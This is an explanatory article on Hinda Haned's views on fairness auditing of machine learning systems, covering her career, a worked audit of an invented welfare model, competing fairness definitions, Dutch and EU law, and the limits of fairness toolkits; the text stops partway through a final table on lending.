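# Hinda Haned's views on fairness auditing: metrics, context and limits

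## Hinda Haned's work and what a fairness audit involves

Hinda Haned is a statistician and data scientist at the University of Amsterdam who has argued publicly since 2019 about how organisations should check for unfairness in machine learning systems, which derive rules for prediction from past examples. Such a check, called a fairness audit, is a structured examination of whether a system's outcomes or errors harm some groups of people more than others. A bank might commission one for its lending model, or a city for a model that selects welfare applications for investigation.

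Haned approaches fairness auditing as a practitioner. Many of her objections to the usual methods concern what a data scientist inside an organisation can know, and her career partly explains this focus.

### From DNA evidence to data science

Haned earned a doctorate in applied statistics at Lyon in 2010. Her thesis was on statistical methods for interpreting forensic DNA mixtures, which are samples containing the DNA of more than one person, according to her entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of professors (*prof. dr. H. Haned, 1983*). She then spent five years at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where, according to the university's notice of her appointment, she developed statistical models and open-source software for complex DNA profiles. This work is somewhat like auditing, because a court relies on a calculation that the judge cannot redo, and open code at least lets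 another expert inspect it. In her inaugural lecture, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable Data Science*, Haned (2019) named forensic evidence as a field where better-performing models would need explanations to remain transparent.

In 2015 Haned moved to the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize as lead data scientist, and she became principal scientist there in 2018. The lecture uses a retail problem, forecasting next week's sales. A new model with more than forty input features outperformed the old one, which relied on past transactions, but users found the new model's results counter-intuitive and saw it as a black box. With A. Lucic and M. de Rijke, she developed a method that identifies which inputs to a badly wrong forecast were outside the range that would have produced a reasonable one. In the lecture's example, one input was 9,628, while the reasonable range was 4,140 to 6,565.

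The researchers then showed these explanations to users and compared their answers with those of a control group. The explanations helped people understand why the model made large errors but had no significant effect on their trust in the model or their support for deploying it. Forecasting sales differs greatly from making welfare decisions, but the result suggests that evidence of a model's failures may not, by itself, determine what people do with the model.

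The university made Haned professor by special appointment of data science on 10 July 2018. A special appointment means that an outside body endows the chair, in her case the foundation Stichting Bèta Plus. According to the appointment notice, she was to develop methods for responsible data science. The notice gave two examples: algorithms should not produce unfair outcomes for a group because of hidden bias in the training data, and their outputs should be understandable both to the people who make decisions and to the people affected by them.

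The Civic AI Lab opened in the summer of 2020, giving such work a municipal setting. It is a joint venture of the City of Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam and the Vrije Universiteit, and the Dutch interior ministry later became a partner. At the opening, the University of Amsterdam said the city would provide a subsidy of €400,000 over four years, while the university would contribute €1.5 million and the Vrije Universiteit €900,000. The money was for five doctoral projects, in education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health. The computer scientist Sennay Ghebreab became scientific director and Haned co-director. The lab builds systems meant to reduce inequality rather than acting as an inspectorate. One project, for example, aimed at a fairer model for dividing money among the city's schools.

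Haned's business, Owls & Arrows, dates from about 2022. *Hinda Haned*, a speaker's biography from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes it as a data science consultancy and algorithmic auditing company. In *From Research to Application In Data Science Teams*, Haned (2022) told would-be entrepreneurs that the product focused on auditing, but that she "actually" helped organisations arrange their data science teams, work out what they needed to get value from data, and adopt rigorous ways of working.

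Some of these posts may not be current. The register of professors shows no end date for the chair. The latest dated source that calls her co-director of the Civic AI Lab is Bruegel's biography for a September 2023 event. The lab is still active, and LAB42, the Amsterdam research community it belongs to, reports that the lab has joined a six-year, €3.1 million project on inclusive cities. Haned was still presenting herself as Owls & Arrows in April 2024. An undated biography, TU Wien's *Hinda Haned*, lists her as senior lead for data analytics at Janssen Biologics, a drug maker in Leiden. That is probably an older job, since her 2022 timeline places her work in retail and pharmaceuticals between about 2015 and 2020.

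### What Haned has said in public

Her statements that bear on fairness auditing are few and short:

- **October 2019.** In the inaugural lecture Haned called fairness a political construct and listed practical obstacles to measuring it.
- **June 2020.** Bilgin and Haned, in *A Practitioner’s Perspective on Fairness in AI*, argued that researchers had tested the available fairness tools under unrealistic conditions; Aysenur Bilgin was then at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science.
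- **November 2020.** Ghebreab, Haned and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *AI for Social Good & Equality of Opportunity*, set out the programme of the Civic AI Lab and complained that organisations often use AI to gain speed and cut costs rather than to promote equal opportunity.
- **February 2021.** The announcement of *Humane Conversations*, a webinar with Ghebreab, gives the pair's argument that researchers should ask whether to build potentially biased systems in the first place.
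- **April 2023.** Haned (2023), in *Your AI is not as useful as you think*, attacked the belief that AI can solve social problems regardless of practical constraints, and included internal audits in a list of things her listeners could do.
- **April 2024.** Haned (2024), in *Introducing DAFI*, presented a letter-grade label, the Data Analytics Functionality Index, for whether a data or AI project is likely to work.

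Four of these six sources are talks or webinars, and slides preserve an argument's headings better than its reasoning. None of the six is an auditing manual, and the public record contains no fairness audit of a named system by Haned. The 2024 talk describes work for clients, including a government-affiliated agency that wanted to use AI to prevent fraud, but the clients are anonymous and the cases don't compare outcomes between groups. Haned has come closest to publishing an audit tool in her work on pay. On her research page, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI*, she offers some basic code for analysing the gap between men's and women's pay, and says many organisations fail to assess it because of poor data and a shortage of transparent tools. Such an analysis compares groups, as an audit does, but it examines an employer rather than an algorithm.

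### An audit of a welfare model, step by step

Haned has published no audit procedure of her own, so the one below is generic and applied to an invented case. A city receives 2,000 welfare applications, and a model selects some for caseworkers to investigate. The city wants to know whether the model treats applicants born abroad worse than those born in the country.

The auditor first **names the possible harm**, because this determines what to count. If the city investigates an applicant whose papers are in order, that applicant may wait weeks for money and have to hand over bank statements. In her lecture, Haned distinguishes two kinds of harm, crediting a 2017 keynote by the researcher Kate Crawford. A *harm of allocation* occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a discount, a job or assistance, from certain groups. A *harm of representation* occurs when a system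 reinforces the subordination of a group along lines of identity such as ethnicity, class or gender.

The delayed payment is a harm of allocation. If the selected files come mostly from immigrants year after year, and officials begin to think of immigrants as likely cheats, that is a harm of representation, even if all of those applicants eventually get the money. Audits are much better at finding the delay than the prejudice, because a tally of decisions shows who had to wait but not what the caseworkers came to believe. The worked example in Haned's lecture deals only with allocation.

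**The auditor chooses which groups to compare.** Country of birth is the *sensitive attribute* here, a personal characteristic, like ethnicity, gender or age, on which unequal treatment is usually unlawful or suspect. Even if the city's model doesn't use country of birth, it may use a *proxy*, a feature that correlates with the sensitive attribute and can stand in for it. Postcode is a common example, because where immigrants live in a few districts, a person's district reveals a good deal about their birthplace. Bilgin and Haned point out that developers may be unaware of such correlations, particularly when they do not hold the sensitive attribute. The auditor therefore often needs the data that the developer had to leave out for legal or confidentiality reasons.

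**Choosing a metric.** The auditor judges the model's predictions against the *ground truth*, the record of correct outcomes, which here means whether each application really was faulty. A *false positive* is a correct application that the model selects for investigation, and a *false negative* is a faulty application that it lets through. "Positive" means only that the model selected the application, which is bad for the applicant here but would be good in hiring. The choice of metric depends on the harm in question. Here the harm falls on people with correct applications, so the auditor compares false positive rates, meaning the share of people with correct applications in each group whom the model selected.

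**The auditor obtains the data.** In the invented case, the city investigates all 2,000 applications for the audit, so the ground truth is complete. Real cities seldom do this. They investigate the files that the model selects, so faulty applications among the rest go unrecorded. Haned's lecture lists unknown sensitive attributes and unavailable outcomes under the heading "Evaluation is hard". Bilgin and Haned ask for a "desirable ground truth". The word "desirable" matters because caseworkers' past decisions may themselves have been unfair.

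The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* warns that incomplete data make an audit more likely to underestimate disparities, and that synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data, tend to hide them. A worrying gap in imperfect data therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but finding no gap in such data is weak evidence of fairness.

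**Compare.** Suppose the count comes out like this:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Correct applications | 900 | 900 |
| Selected anyway (false positives) | 81 | 180 |
| False positive rate | 9% | 20% |
| Faulty applications | 100 | 100 |
| Let through (false negatives) | 40 | 30 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 30% |

Faulty applications are equally common in the two groups. Yet among people whose applications are correct, those born abroad are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those born in the country. The model also misses a larger share of the faulty applications from people born in the country. The auditor also has to check whether chance could have produced the gap. With 900 correct applications in each group it almost certainly did not, though it easily could have with only 20 in each.

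The city still has to decide what to do after seeing the table. It could keep the model and accept the gap, stop using the model, or attempt *mitigation*, which means changing the data, the model or its outputs to meet a chosen definition of fairness. Mitigation may cause the model to miss more faulty applications. The figures will become outdated as applicants and rules change, so Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) advises auditors to repeat their audits, and also to work with social scientists and lawyers. In 2019, Haned complained that nobody monitors the effects of fairness interventions over time.

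### Three views of what audits can do

People who would agree on every figure in that table still disagree about what it is worth.

On one view, software can measure unfairness and then correct it. Most of the research effort in the 2010s went into this approach. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes a fast-growing literature centred on statistical definitions of fairness and on algorithms to detect and reduce bias as those definitions specify it. Ready-made toolkits made the results of that work available to any developer. The approach has considerable appeal because a city that commits itself to a numerical measure of fairness can repeat the test the next year, and outsiders can hold it to the result. But the same study, based on interviews with 35 practitioners in 25 product teams and a survey of another 267, observes that the early design of such tools often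 seemed to be driven more by the available methods than by real-world needs.

Haned holds that the measurement depends on context and on choices people make before anyone computes anything. "Someone decides", she says in her lecture. In the welfare case, somebody decided to compare people by birthplace and to treat needless investigations as more important than missed errors, and somebody will have to decide how large a gap is too large. The researcher Hilde Weerts makes a similar point in *Home stretch the fairness of algorithms*, a report in Cursor, the newspaper of Eindhoven University of Technology. She says that the many human choices in developing an algorithm can lead to discrimination. The figures can still be useful, but readers learn rather little from a figure without an account of the choices behind it.

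The most sceptical view is that audits mostly legitimise harmful systems. Part of the case is what Putman, Lewis and Rudoler call fairness washing, in which an organisation reports only the fairness measures on which its algorithm does well. Another part concerns audits carried out in good faith. In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) observe that audits typically apply general methods and formal standards to opaque systems, and they want to reimagine auditing as an inquiry into "matters of concern" rather than matters of fact. Neither work fully supports the sceptical view, since full reporting would prevent fairness washing and Geiger, Tandon and colleagues want to change auditing rather than abandon it. The sceptic has to show that even a complete and honest audit lends respectability to a system the city should never have bought. Haned and Ghebreab came close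 to that idea in their 2021 webinar, when they asked whether such systems should exist at all, but Haned was still recommending audits two years later.

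## Who chooses the fairness definition, and what the choice costs

Haned wrote on a 2019 slide that fairness is "a political construct: someone decides". In the welfare example, the auditor chose to compare false positive rates. Another auditor might have compared the share of each group that the model selected, or how often its selections were correct, and could have defended either choice from the research literature.

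On the same slide, Haned states a bolder "core principle", which is to avoid bias even where the data support it, so as not to perpetuate existing discrimination. If a bank's records show that one group repays its loans less often, a model that follows the records will lend to that group less. On Haned's principle, the bank should resist this even if the records are accurate. Someone could agree that fairness is a political choice and still think the right choice is to follow accurate records.

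### Three definitions and one example

Let Y stand for the truth about a person (1 if they qualify, 0 if they don't), D for the model's decision (1 if it selects them) and A for their group. P(D = 1 | A = a) is then the probability that the model selects a person, given that they belong to group a. Three common definitions are:

- *Statistical parity*: P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b). The model selects the same share of each group.
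- *Equal opportunity*: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = b). Among people who truly qualify, the model selects the same share in each group. This share is the true positive rate.
- *Equal precision*, or predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b). Among the people the model selects, the same share truly qualify in each group.

In her slides, Haned defines only statistical parity. In her example, 80% of one group and 20% of the other receive the positive outcome, and a "fairness intervention" moves both groups to 50%. On the next slide, she asks what the intervention costs but gives no answer. A few slides later, she cites a paper on the price of fairness in location-based advertising.

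The intervention's effect on accuracy is easy to calculate with some added assumptions. The plus and minus signs on the slide are consistent with ten people in each group. Two further assumptions, which Haned does not make, are that eight people in the first group and two in the second are qualified, and that the classifier is perfect at first. After the intervention, it selects five people from each group, taking qualified people first.

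| Selected from the 80% and 20% groups | True positive rates | Precision | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 (before) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 100% |
| 5 and 5 (Haned's intervention) | 62.5% and 100% | 100% and 40% | 70% |
| 8 and 8 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 25% | 70% |
| 2 and 2 | 25% and 100% | 100% and 100% | 70% |

Equal opportunity and equal precision held before the intervention but not after it. Three qualified people in the 80% group lose their places to three unqualified people in the 20% group.

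The last two rows show other ways of reaching statistical parity. Accuracy is 70% in both, but the errors affect different people. If the organisation selects eight from each group, every qualified person is selected and equal opportunity still holds, but it has to find six more places. If those places are loans, six people may get debts they can't repay. If it selects two from each group, six qualified people are rejected and nobody in the 20% group is better off. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, warns of this kind of result, known as levelling down, in which a developer closes a gap by making the better-placed group worse off. Whoever chooses statistical parity therefore still has to choose how many people to select, and that second choice may matter more to the people concerned.

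### If the records are wrong

The calculation relied on the records being correct. Suppose instead that five people in each group qualify, but the records show eight in the first group and two in the second because past caseworkers favoured the first. They passed three unqualified people in the first group and turned down three qualified people in the second. In an audit based on these records, a classifier that reproduces them would have 100% accuracy and satisfy equal opportunity. Its true accuracy would be 70%, and it would find every qualified person in the first group but only 40% of those in the second.

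Equal opportunity does not detect the prejudice because the prejudice is in Y, the recorded outcomes. Statistical parity does not use Y, so it exposes the gap, which is the best argument for Haned's core principle. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for its own developers, lists this immunity to errors in the records among the advantages of statistical parity.

Exposing the gap doesn't repair it, however, because giving each group five places corrects the number of places without showing who should have them. If the model has to pick at random among people with the same record, it will on average select about three of the five qualified people in each group. True positive rate and precision are then both 62.5% in each group, so all three definitions hold on average, but accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. Weerts makes the same objection about recruitment. An employer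 may suspect that prejudice shaped its past hiring without knowing which CVs it wrongly rejected, so equalising error rates reaches the right people only by luck. She would rather collect better data.

It is also impossible to tell from the dataset alone whether a difference between groups comes from faulty measurement or from real inequality. Weerts cites an American algorithm for allocating extra medical care, which predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Patients of colour were on average less well insured and had less money spent on their treatment, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Predicting chronic conditions instead made the scores less skewed. The cost figures may have been accurate, but the developers were wrong to treat them as a measure of need.

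Weerts's other medical example is harder to reconcile with Haned's rule against bias "even if it is supported by data". An accurate model of breast cancer risk will score women far higher than men, and a clinic that follows it will invite more women for screening. Weerts thinks this difference in treatment can be justified, but Haned's rule, taken literally, would forbid it. Haned probably didn't intend that, since her stated reason for the rule is to avoid perpetuating discrimination, which the screening doesn't do. But then the rule applies only after someone has established that a pattern stems from discrimination, and the slides offer no method for doing so.

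### Why no model can satisfy every definition

Two mathematical results, which Haned does not cite on her slides, show when it is impossible to satisfy all the fairness definitions at once.

Alexandra Chouldechova published one of them in 2017. Write p for a group's *base rate*, the share of its members who are truly positive, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. By simple counting, every group satisfies

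FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, if the base rates are 80% and 20%, and a model has 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups, its false positive rate is 80% in the first group and 5% in the second.

The result holds only if the base rates differ and the model makes some false positives. Without false positives, both sides are zero, which is why the perfect classifier in the first row of the table could satisfy equal opportunity and equal precision together.

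Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for models that produce risk scores. They considered three requirements. Scores should be *calibrated* in each group, so that 30% of the people who receive a score of 0.3 turn out positive. The average score of people who are truly positive should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who are truly negative. A model can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

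The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, software used in parts of the United States to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* that the news organisation ProPublica found black offenders were twice as likely as white offenders to be labelled high risk and then not reoffend. Other researchers tested calibration or precision instead and found no unfairness. Barr and colleagues conclude that a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether a model is fair and both have a good case.

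These theorems support Haned's claim that someone has to choose, but they don't establish which definition to give up, or that politicians rather than statisticians should make the choice. In the welfare example, the city could not use either theorem to defend its gap in false positives, because faulty applications were equally common among applicants born in the country and those born abroad.

### Equal outcomes or equal treatment

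In 2019 Haned described fairness in terms of how outcomes are assigned to groups. In her 2024 talk on the DAFI label, she defined it as "No difference of treatment based on personal characteristics".

The two can conflict, as the 80/20 example shows. To select five people from each group, the model needs data on who belongs to which. A developer would typically set a lower pass mark for the 20% group, so two people with the same score could receive different decisions because of a personal characteristic. If the developer applies one pass mark to everyone, treatment is equal in this narrow sense, but the gap of 80% to 20% remains. Weerts points out that deleting the sensitive attribute and its most obvious proxies is also unlikely to close the gap if the model is accurate enough.

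Dutch law includes both ideas. *Direct discrimination* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows few exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* means applying an apparently neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group without an objective justification. One exception to the ban on direct discrimination is positive action. It lets an organisation favour women or members of ethnic minorities to reduce an actual disadvantage, if the measure is proportionate. For Weerts, whether a lower pass mark qualifies as positive action is a difficult question of values.

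The 2024 line is a single entry on a slide of general principles, and "treatment" may be meant to include the effects of neutral rules, so it doesn't show that Haned changed her mind. But an auditor could not use the line as written, because its literal meaning forbids the intervention that Haned presented in 2019.

### What context adds

Haned approaches the problem of choosing a definition by looking beyond the model. In her 2019 lecture, she proposes a "human-centric approach", which means finding out how users, stakeholders, regulators and data scientists experience a system and how it affects them. The abstract, in Amsterdam Data Science's *Inaugural Lecture*, puts "end-users" at the centre and lists citizens, customers, doctors and policy makers.

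That list covers people who want different things. A doctor uses a diagnostic model, but the patient suffers the consequences of its mistakes. A shop may want to send discounts to the customers most likely to spend more as a result, whatever the effect on everyone else. Haned includes such conflicts, as "stakeholders goals vs. fairness goals", on her slide of practical limitations. So consulting the stakeholders will reveal which errors hurt whom, but they may still disagree.

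She also quotes the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan on the need to consider a model within the social and technical system around it. For example, when the Dutch student finance agency DUO checked students who claimed to live away from home, staff picked those with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students, according to Weerts. An audit of the scoring model alone would miss this selection by staff. Conversely, an overworked recruiter may accept a model's ranking too readily, so that a small bias in the ranking directly affects who is hired.

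Context in this sense gives the person who decides better facts, but it doesn't identify that person. Haned never says in the slides who the "someone" should be.

### Choosing by procedure

The case for a fixed procedure is that an organisation allowed to appeal to context can look at its results first and then justify the fairness definition on which it does best. This is harder if it has to follow written steps and record its answers beforehand, and outsiders can then check its reasoning.

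The City of Amsterdam recommends a *fairness tree*, a series of questions that leads to a metric. It comes from Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit developed at the University of Chicago. For the welfare model, the city would first decide whether it cares about unequal representation among the people selected or about unequal errors, and it would choose errors. It would then decide whether it trusts the labels, which are the recorded outcomes. It does trust them, because in this invented case it investigated every application. Next, it would classify the intervention as punitive or assistive. An investigation can hurt the applicant, so it is punitive, and false positives matter most.

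One question remains: whose errors concern the city most? There are three possible answers, and each leads to a different metric. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the figures from the earlier example give:

| Whom the city is most concerned about | Metric | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size | 8.1% | 18% |
| People it investigates | False discovery rate: share of investigations that find nothing wrong | 57% | 72% |
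| People with correct applications | False positive rate | 9% | 20% |

Applicants born abroad do worse on all three measures. Their figure is more than double that of other applicants on the first and third, but only a quarter higher on the false discovery rate. A city that wanted the gap to look small could choose to report the false discovery rate.

The tree is still useful because it rules out metrics unrelated to the harm, and a policy maker can follow it without knowing statistics. The city doesn't claim that the tree settles everything. It advises developers to discuss definitions with decision makers and a representative sample of the people affected, and to agree with stakeholders on how large a gap calls for action, since there is no accepted method for deciding this. Its weakest advice is that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets, although fraud records, its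 own running example, are often incomplete.

Barr and colleagues offer a more elaborate flowchart with twelve criteria. The user has to establish, among other things, whether rules require equity between groups, whether base rates are equal, and whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. If rules require equity, Barr and colleagues recommend statistical parity. If base rates differ markedly without an apparent cause, they advise against metrics that compare yes-or-no decisions and recommend working with the model's scores.

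The two guides disagree about whether to compare error rates when auditing a model that predicts reoffending. Barr and colleagues regard it as widely accepted that this was the wrong test for COMPAS, because the base rates differed. The City of Amsterdam gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending and says it discriminates if it produces substantially more false positives for people of non-Dutch ethnicity. An auditor's choice of guide therefore largely determines the verdict.

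### The legal test

Legislators and judges have already made some of the choices, so discrimination law offers an independent check on both positions. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) commissioned Weerts, of Eindhoven University of Technology, to compare fairness metrics with the legal test. She reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. Her report is dated January 2026, and the institute published its own summary, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), in March.

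Haned finds that the test for indirect discrimination overlaps with fairness metrics, since both essentially compare outcomes between groups. How far the two agree depends on which outcomes the auditor compares, which characteristics define the groups, which population serves as the reference, and what gap the organisation accepts and why. For fraud checks in one branch of small business, for example, the relevant comparison is with the ethnic make-up of that branch, not of the whole country.

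The closest match is usually a metric missing from both Haned's slides and the fairness tree, *conditional* statistical parity, which compares selection rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In Weerts's invented example, an employer selects 60% of male applicants and 33% of female applicants. Among those with little work experience the rates are 40% and 30%, and among those with a lot they are 80% for both. Experience explains most of the gap, but the employer must still show that the job requires it. (Equal opportunity is the same idea, with being qualified as the relevant respect.)

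Metrics can't settle the rest of the test, which requires an organisation that disadvantages a protected group to show that it pursues a legitimate aim by suitable, necessary and proportionate means. An alternative that discriminates less counts as reasonable even if it costs marginally more or works slightly less well. A fall in accuracy from 100% to 70%, as in the 80/20 example, is not slight. But if the records behind the 100% figure reflected prejudice, the original model may not have been suitable. Weerts also rejects the popular American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. The rule has no legal standing in the Netherlands, and even in the United States it doesn't settle whether there was discrimination.

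This comparison favours Haned over the advocates of procedure, though not on every point. Weerts urges caution with the fairness tree because an organisation must be able to explain why a metric suits its particular algorithm, and following the tree's branches doesn't explain that. Some of her interviewees describe the harm in plain language before they look for a metric. She also finds that calibration, one of the measures Barr and colleagues recommend, is generally less useful for the legal test than selection or error rates, because it shows little about who gets selected. But none of the 14 interviewees used automatic correction methods like the one behind Haned's 50/50 intervention, and several were reluctant to.

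The law doesn't fully endorse Haned's core principle, since it permits some differences that the data support. "Someone decides" is also an incomplete description of a country with equality legislation, where a court can overrule whoever decided first, though few cases reach court. Several of the data professionals told Weerts that weighing a model's benefits against its unequal effects should not be left to them, but too often was. They wanted to learn how other organisations had handled the same decision, but most of those discussions take place in private.

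## Whether ready-made toolkits can audit real systems

Once the city has chosen its fairness definition and written down its reasons, it could download a fairness toolkit such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn or the University of Chicago's Aequitas. The user supplies a table with one row per person, showing the model's decision, the true outcome and the person's group, and the software computes the metrics. Haned objects that working data scientists seldom have such a table.

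### The 2020 post

Bilgin and Haned, writing as practising data scientists, published their post with Amsterdam Data Science on 19 June 2020. They complained that developers had tested the existing tools "under unrealistic scenarios". The tests usually used two datasets: COMPAS, which holds American reoffending records, and German credit, a public file on loan applicants. Both datasets record sensitive attributes, so a researcher can see which correlations produce the bias and correct for them.

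Bilgin and Haned say developers often have to work without these attributes and may not notice the proxies for them, which makes fairness corrections difficult and "sometimes impossible". Developers also cannot count on having the "desirable ground truth" that a test needs. The post sets aside the wider question of whether an algorithm is the right place to fix a social problem. Haned (2021) repeated the objection in a talk, *Defining and mitigating algorithmic bias*, listing known attributes and available outcomes as "unrealistic assumptions" of mitigation algorithms. She added that the algorithms' results are sensitive to changes in a dataset's composition and to how an analyst prepares it.

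The post conflates using a sensitive attribute in a model with using it to audit the model. A rule that keeps birthplace out of the model doesn't stop an auditor from holding it in a separate file, which is enough for most fairness metrics. Missing data would also defeat a manual audit, so the objection applies to any audit based on counting. Toolkits have the additional problem that their output looks just as tidy when the table is incomplete.

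### When only investigated cases have outcomes

In the invented welfare audit, the city investigated all 2,000 applications. Normally it would investigate only the 391 that the model selected, and its records would look like this:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigated, correct | 81 | 180 |
| Investigated, faulty | 60 | 70 |
| Never investigated | 859 | 750 |

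An analyst might upload only the 391 files with a known outcome. The model selected every correct application among them, so both groups have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of 0%, and the toolkit would show perfect equality.

Alternatively, the analyst might count the other 1,609 applications as correct. The false positive rates are then 8.6% and 19.4%, close to the true 9% and 20%. But the false negative rates are still zero, when the true rates are 40% and 30%. In the records, 6% of applications from people born in the country and 7% of those from people born abroad appear faulty, although the true figure is 10% for both. If the city retrains the model on these records, the model may learn a difference that its own selections created.

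The city can therefore still use some metrics even though outcomes are missing. It can calculate how often it investigates each group and how often it finds nothing. Because most applications are correct, it can also estimate the false positive rate well, which measures the harm it cared about most. But it can't find out whose faulty applications the model misses.

If the city investigated 100 randomly chosen unselected files from each group, it could estimate each group's false positive rate to within about a percentage point. But it would find only four or five faulty applications per group, too few to compare false negatives, and it would investigate about 190 people with correct applications just for the audit.

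Banks have a harder problem, because they can learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid only by making the loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, note that the outcomes of rejected people are never observed in lending or hiring. They also warn that experiments to collect this data can be unethical, as deciding bail by coin toss would be.

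### When nobody recorded the sensitive attribute

Without birthplace data, the city can calculate only an overall false positive rate, 14.5%. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. In the older survey behind *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, 70% of the respondents who were asked said that tools for auditing without individual demographics would be very or extremely useful.

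The usual substitute is a proxy, such as district. Suppose 80% of the applicants born abroad live in certain districts, along with 20% of those born in the country. If the model ignores district, the false positive rate is 17.8% in those districts and 11.2% elsewhere, so a true gap of 11 percentage points appears as less than seven. If the model selects by district alone, the rates are 23.7% and 5.3%, and the same true gap appears as more than 18 points. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) also warns that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

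Practitioners know the risk of inferring demographics. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* cites a data scientist in automated hiring whose team decided not to use the "SETHtimator", a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and IP addresses, after finding it buggy. Others accept the risk, including Airbnb, whose Project Lighthouse uses proxies and privacy-preserving methods to look for discrimination, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

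*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) describes a more cautious method, which combines an organisation's own file with public data that do contain the attribute. It finds every joint distribution that fits both sources, so the auditor gets a range for the metric. For example, if the city had only the false positive rates by district (17.8% and 11.2%) and census figures on who lives where, the rate for applicants born abroad could be anything from 0% to 29%. More detailed public data would narrow this range, but even a wide range shows the auditor how little the data can establish.

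### What EU law now allows

The legal obstacle is smaller than in 2020. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and birthplace are not on the list, though birthplace may count where it reveals ethnic origin.

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop AI for uses such as hiring, process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, traces the exception to providers' duty to examine their training, validation and testing data for bias. The exception didn't cover a city that used a model built by someone else, because the city was a *deployer*.

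The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and replaced it with a broader Article 4a, which has applied since late July 2026. The new article also covers deployers, as well as providers of systems that are not high-risk. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. In January the EU's data protection bodies had asked legislators to keep such processing strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text does. An organisation must meet six conditions:

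- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits re-use of the data and protects them, for example with pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- It records why the processing was necessary.

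Two of these conditions make Haned's proposals harder to carry out. She wants organisations to monitor fairness interventions over time, but an organisation that has deleted the ethnicity data after a correction will have to collect them again for the next audit. Bilgin and Haned also want companies to exchange data with universities, but Article 4a offers no basis for exchanging special categories of data. The ban on access could also complicate an outside auditor's work, depending on how courts interpret "other parties".

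The new article allows the organisations it has added to make these checks but doesn't require them to. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias, but for systems that are high-risk because of their use, the obligations now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even with legal permission, if the city never asked applicants about their ethnicity, it still has to ask, and they can refuse.

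### What happens after a correction

Haned complained in 2019 that nobody monitors fairness interventions, and right afterwards cited *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) without explaining its result. The paper showed that a parity rule can leave the group it is meant to help worse off.

Their model has a bank lending to two groups. A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score and a default lowers it. If a person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change in their score after getting a loan is

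Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ the (negative) change from defaulting. The average change for a group is the sum of π(x)τ(x)Δ(x) over all scores, where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) the probability that the bank lends to them. The bank maximises its profit, either freely or subject to a fairness rule.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points and a default subtracts 100. A loan helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if that chance is above 80%. The disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 repay with probability 90%, 20 with probability 70% and 60 with probability 40%. In the other group, 70% of members repay with probability 90% and the rest with probability 40%.

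| The bank's policy | Share of the disadvantaged group that gets loans | Average change in its scores |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 20% | +7 |
| Statistical parity, other group has 300 members | 40% | +8 |
| Statistical parity, other group has 2,000 members | 70% | −4 |

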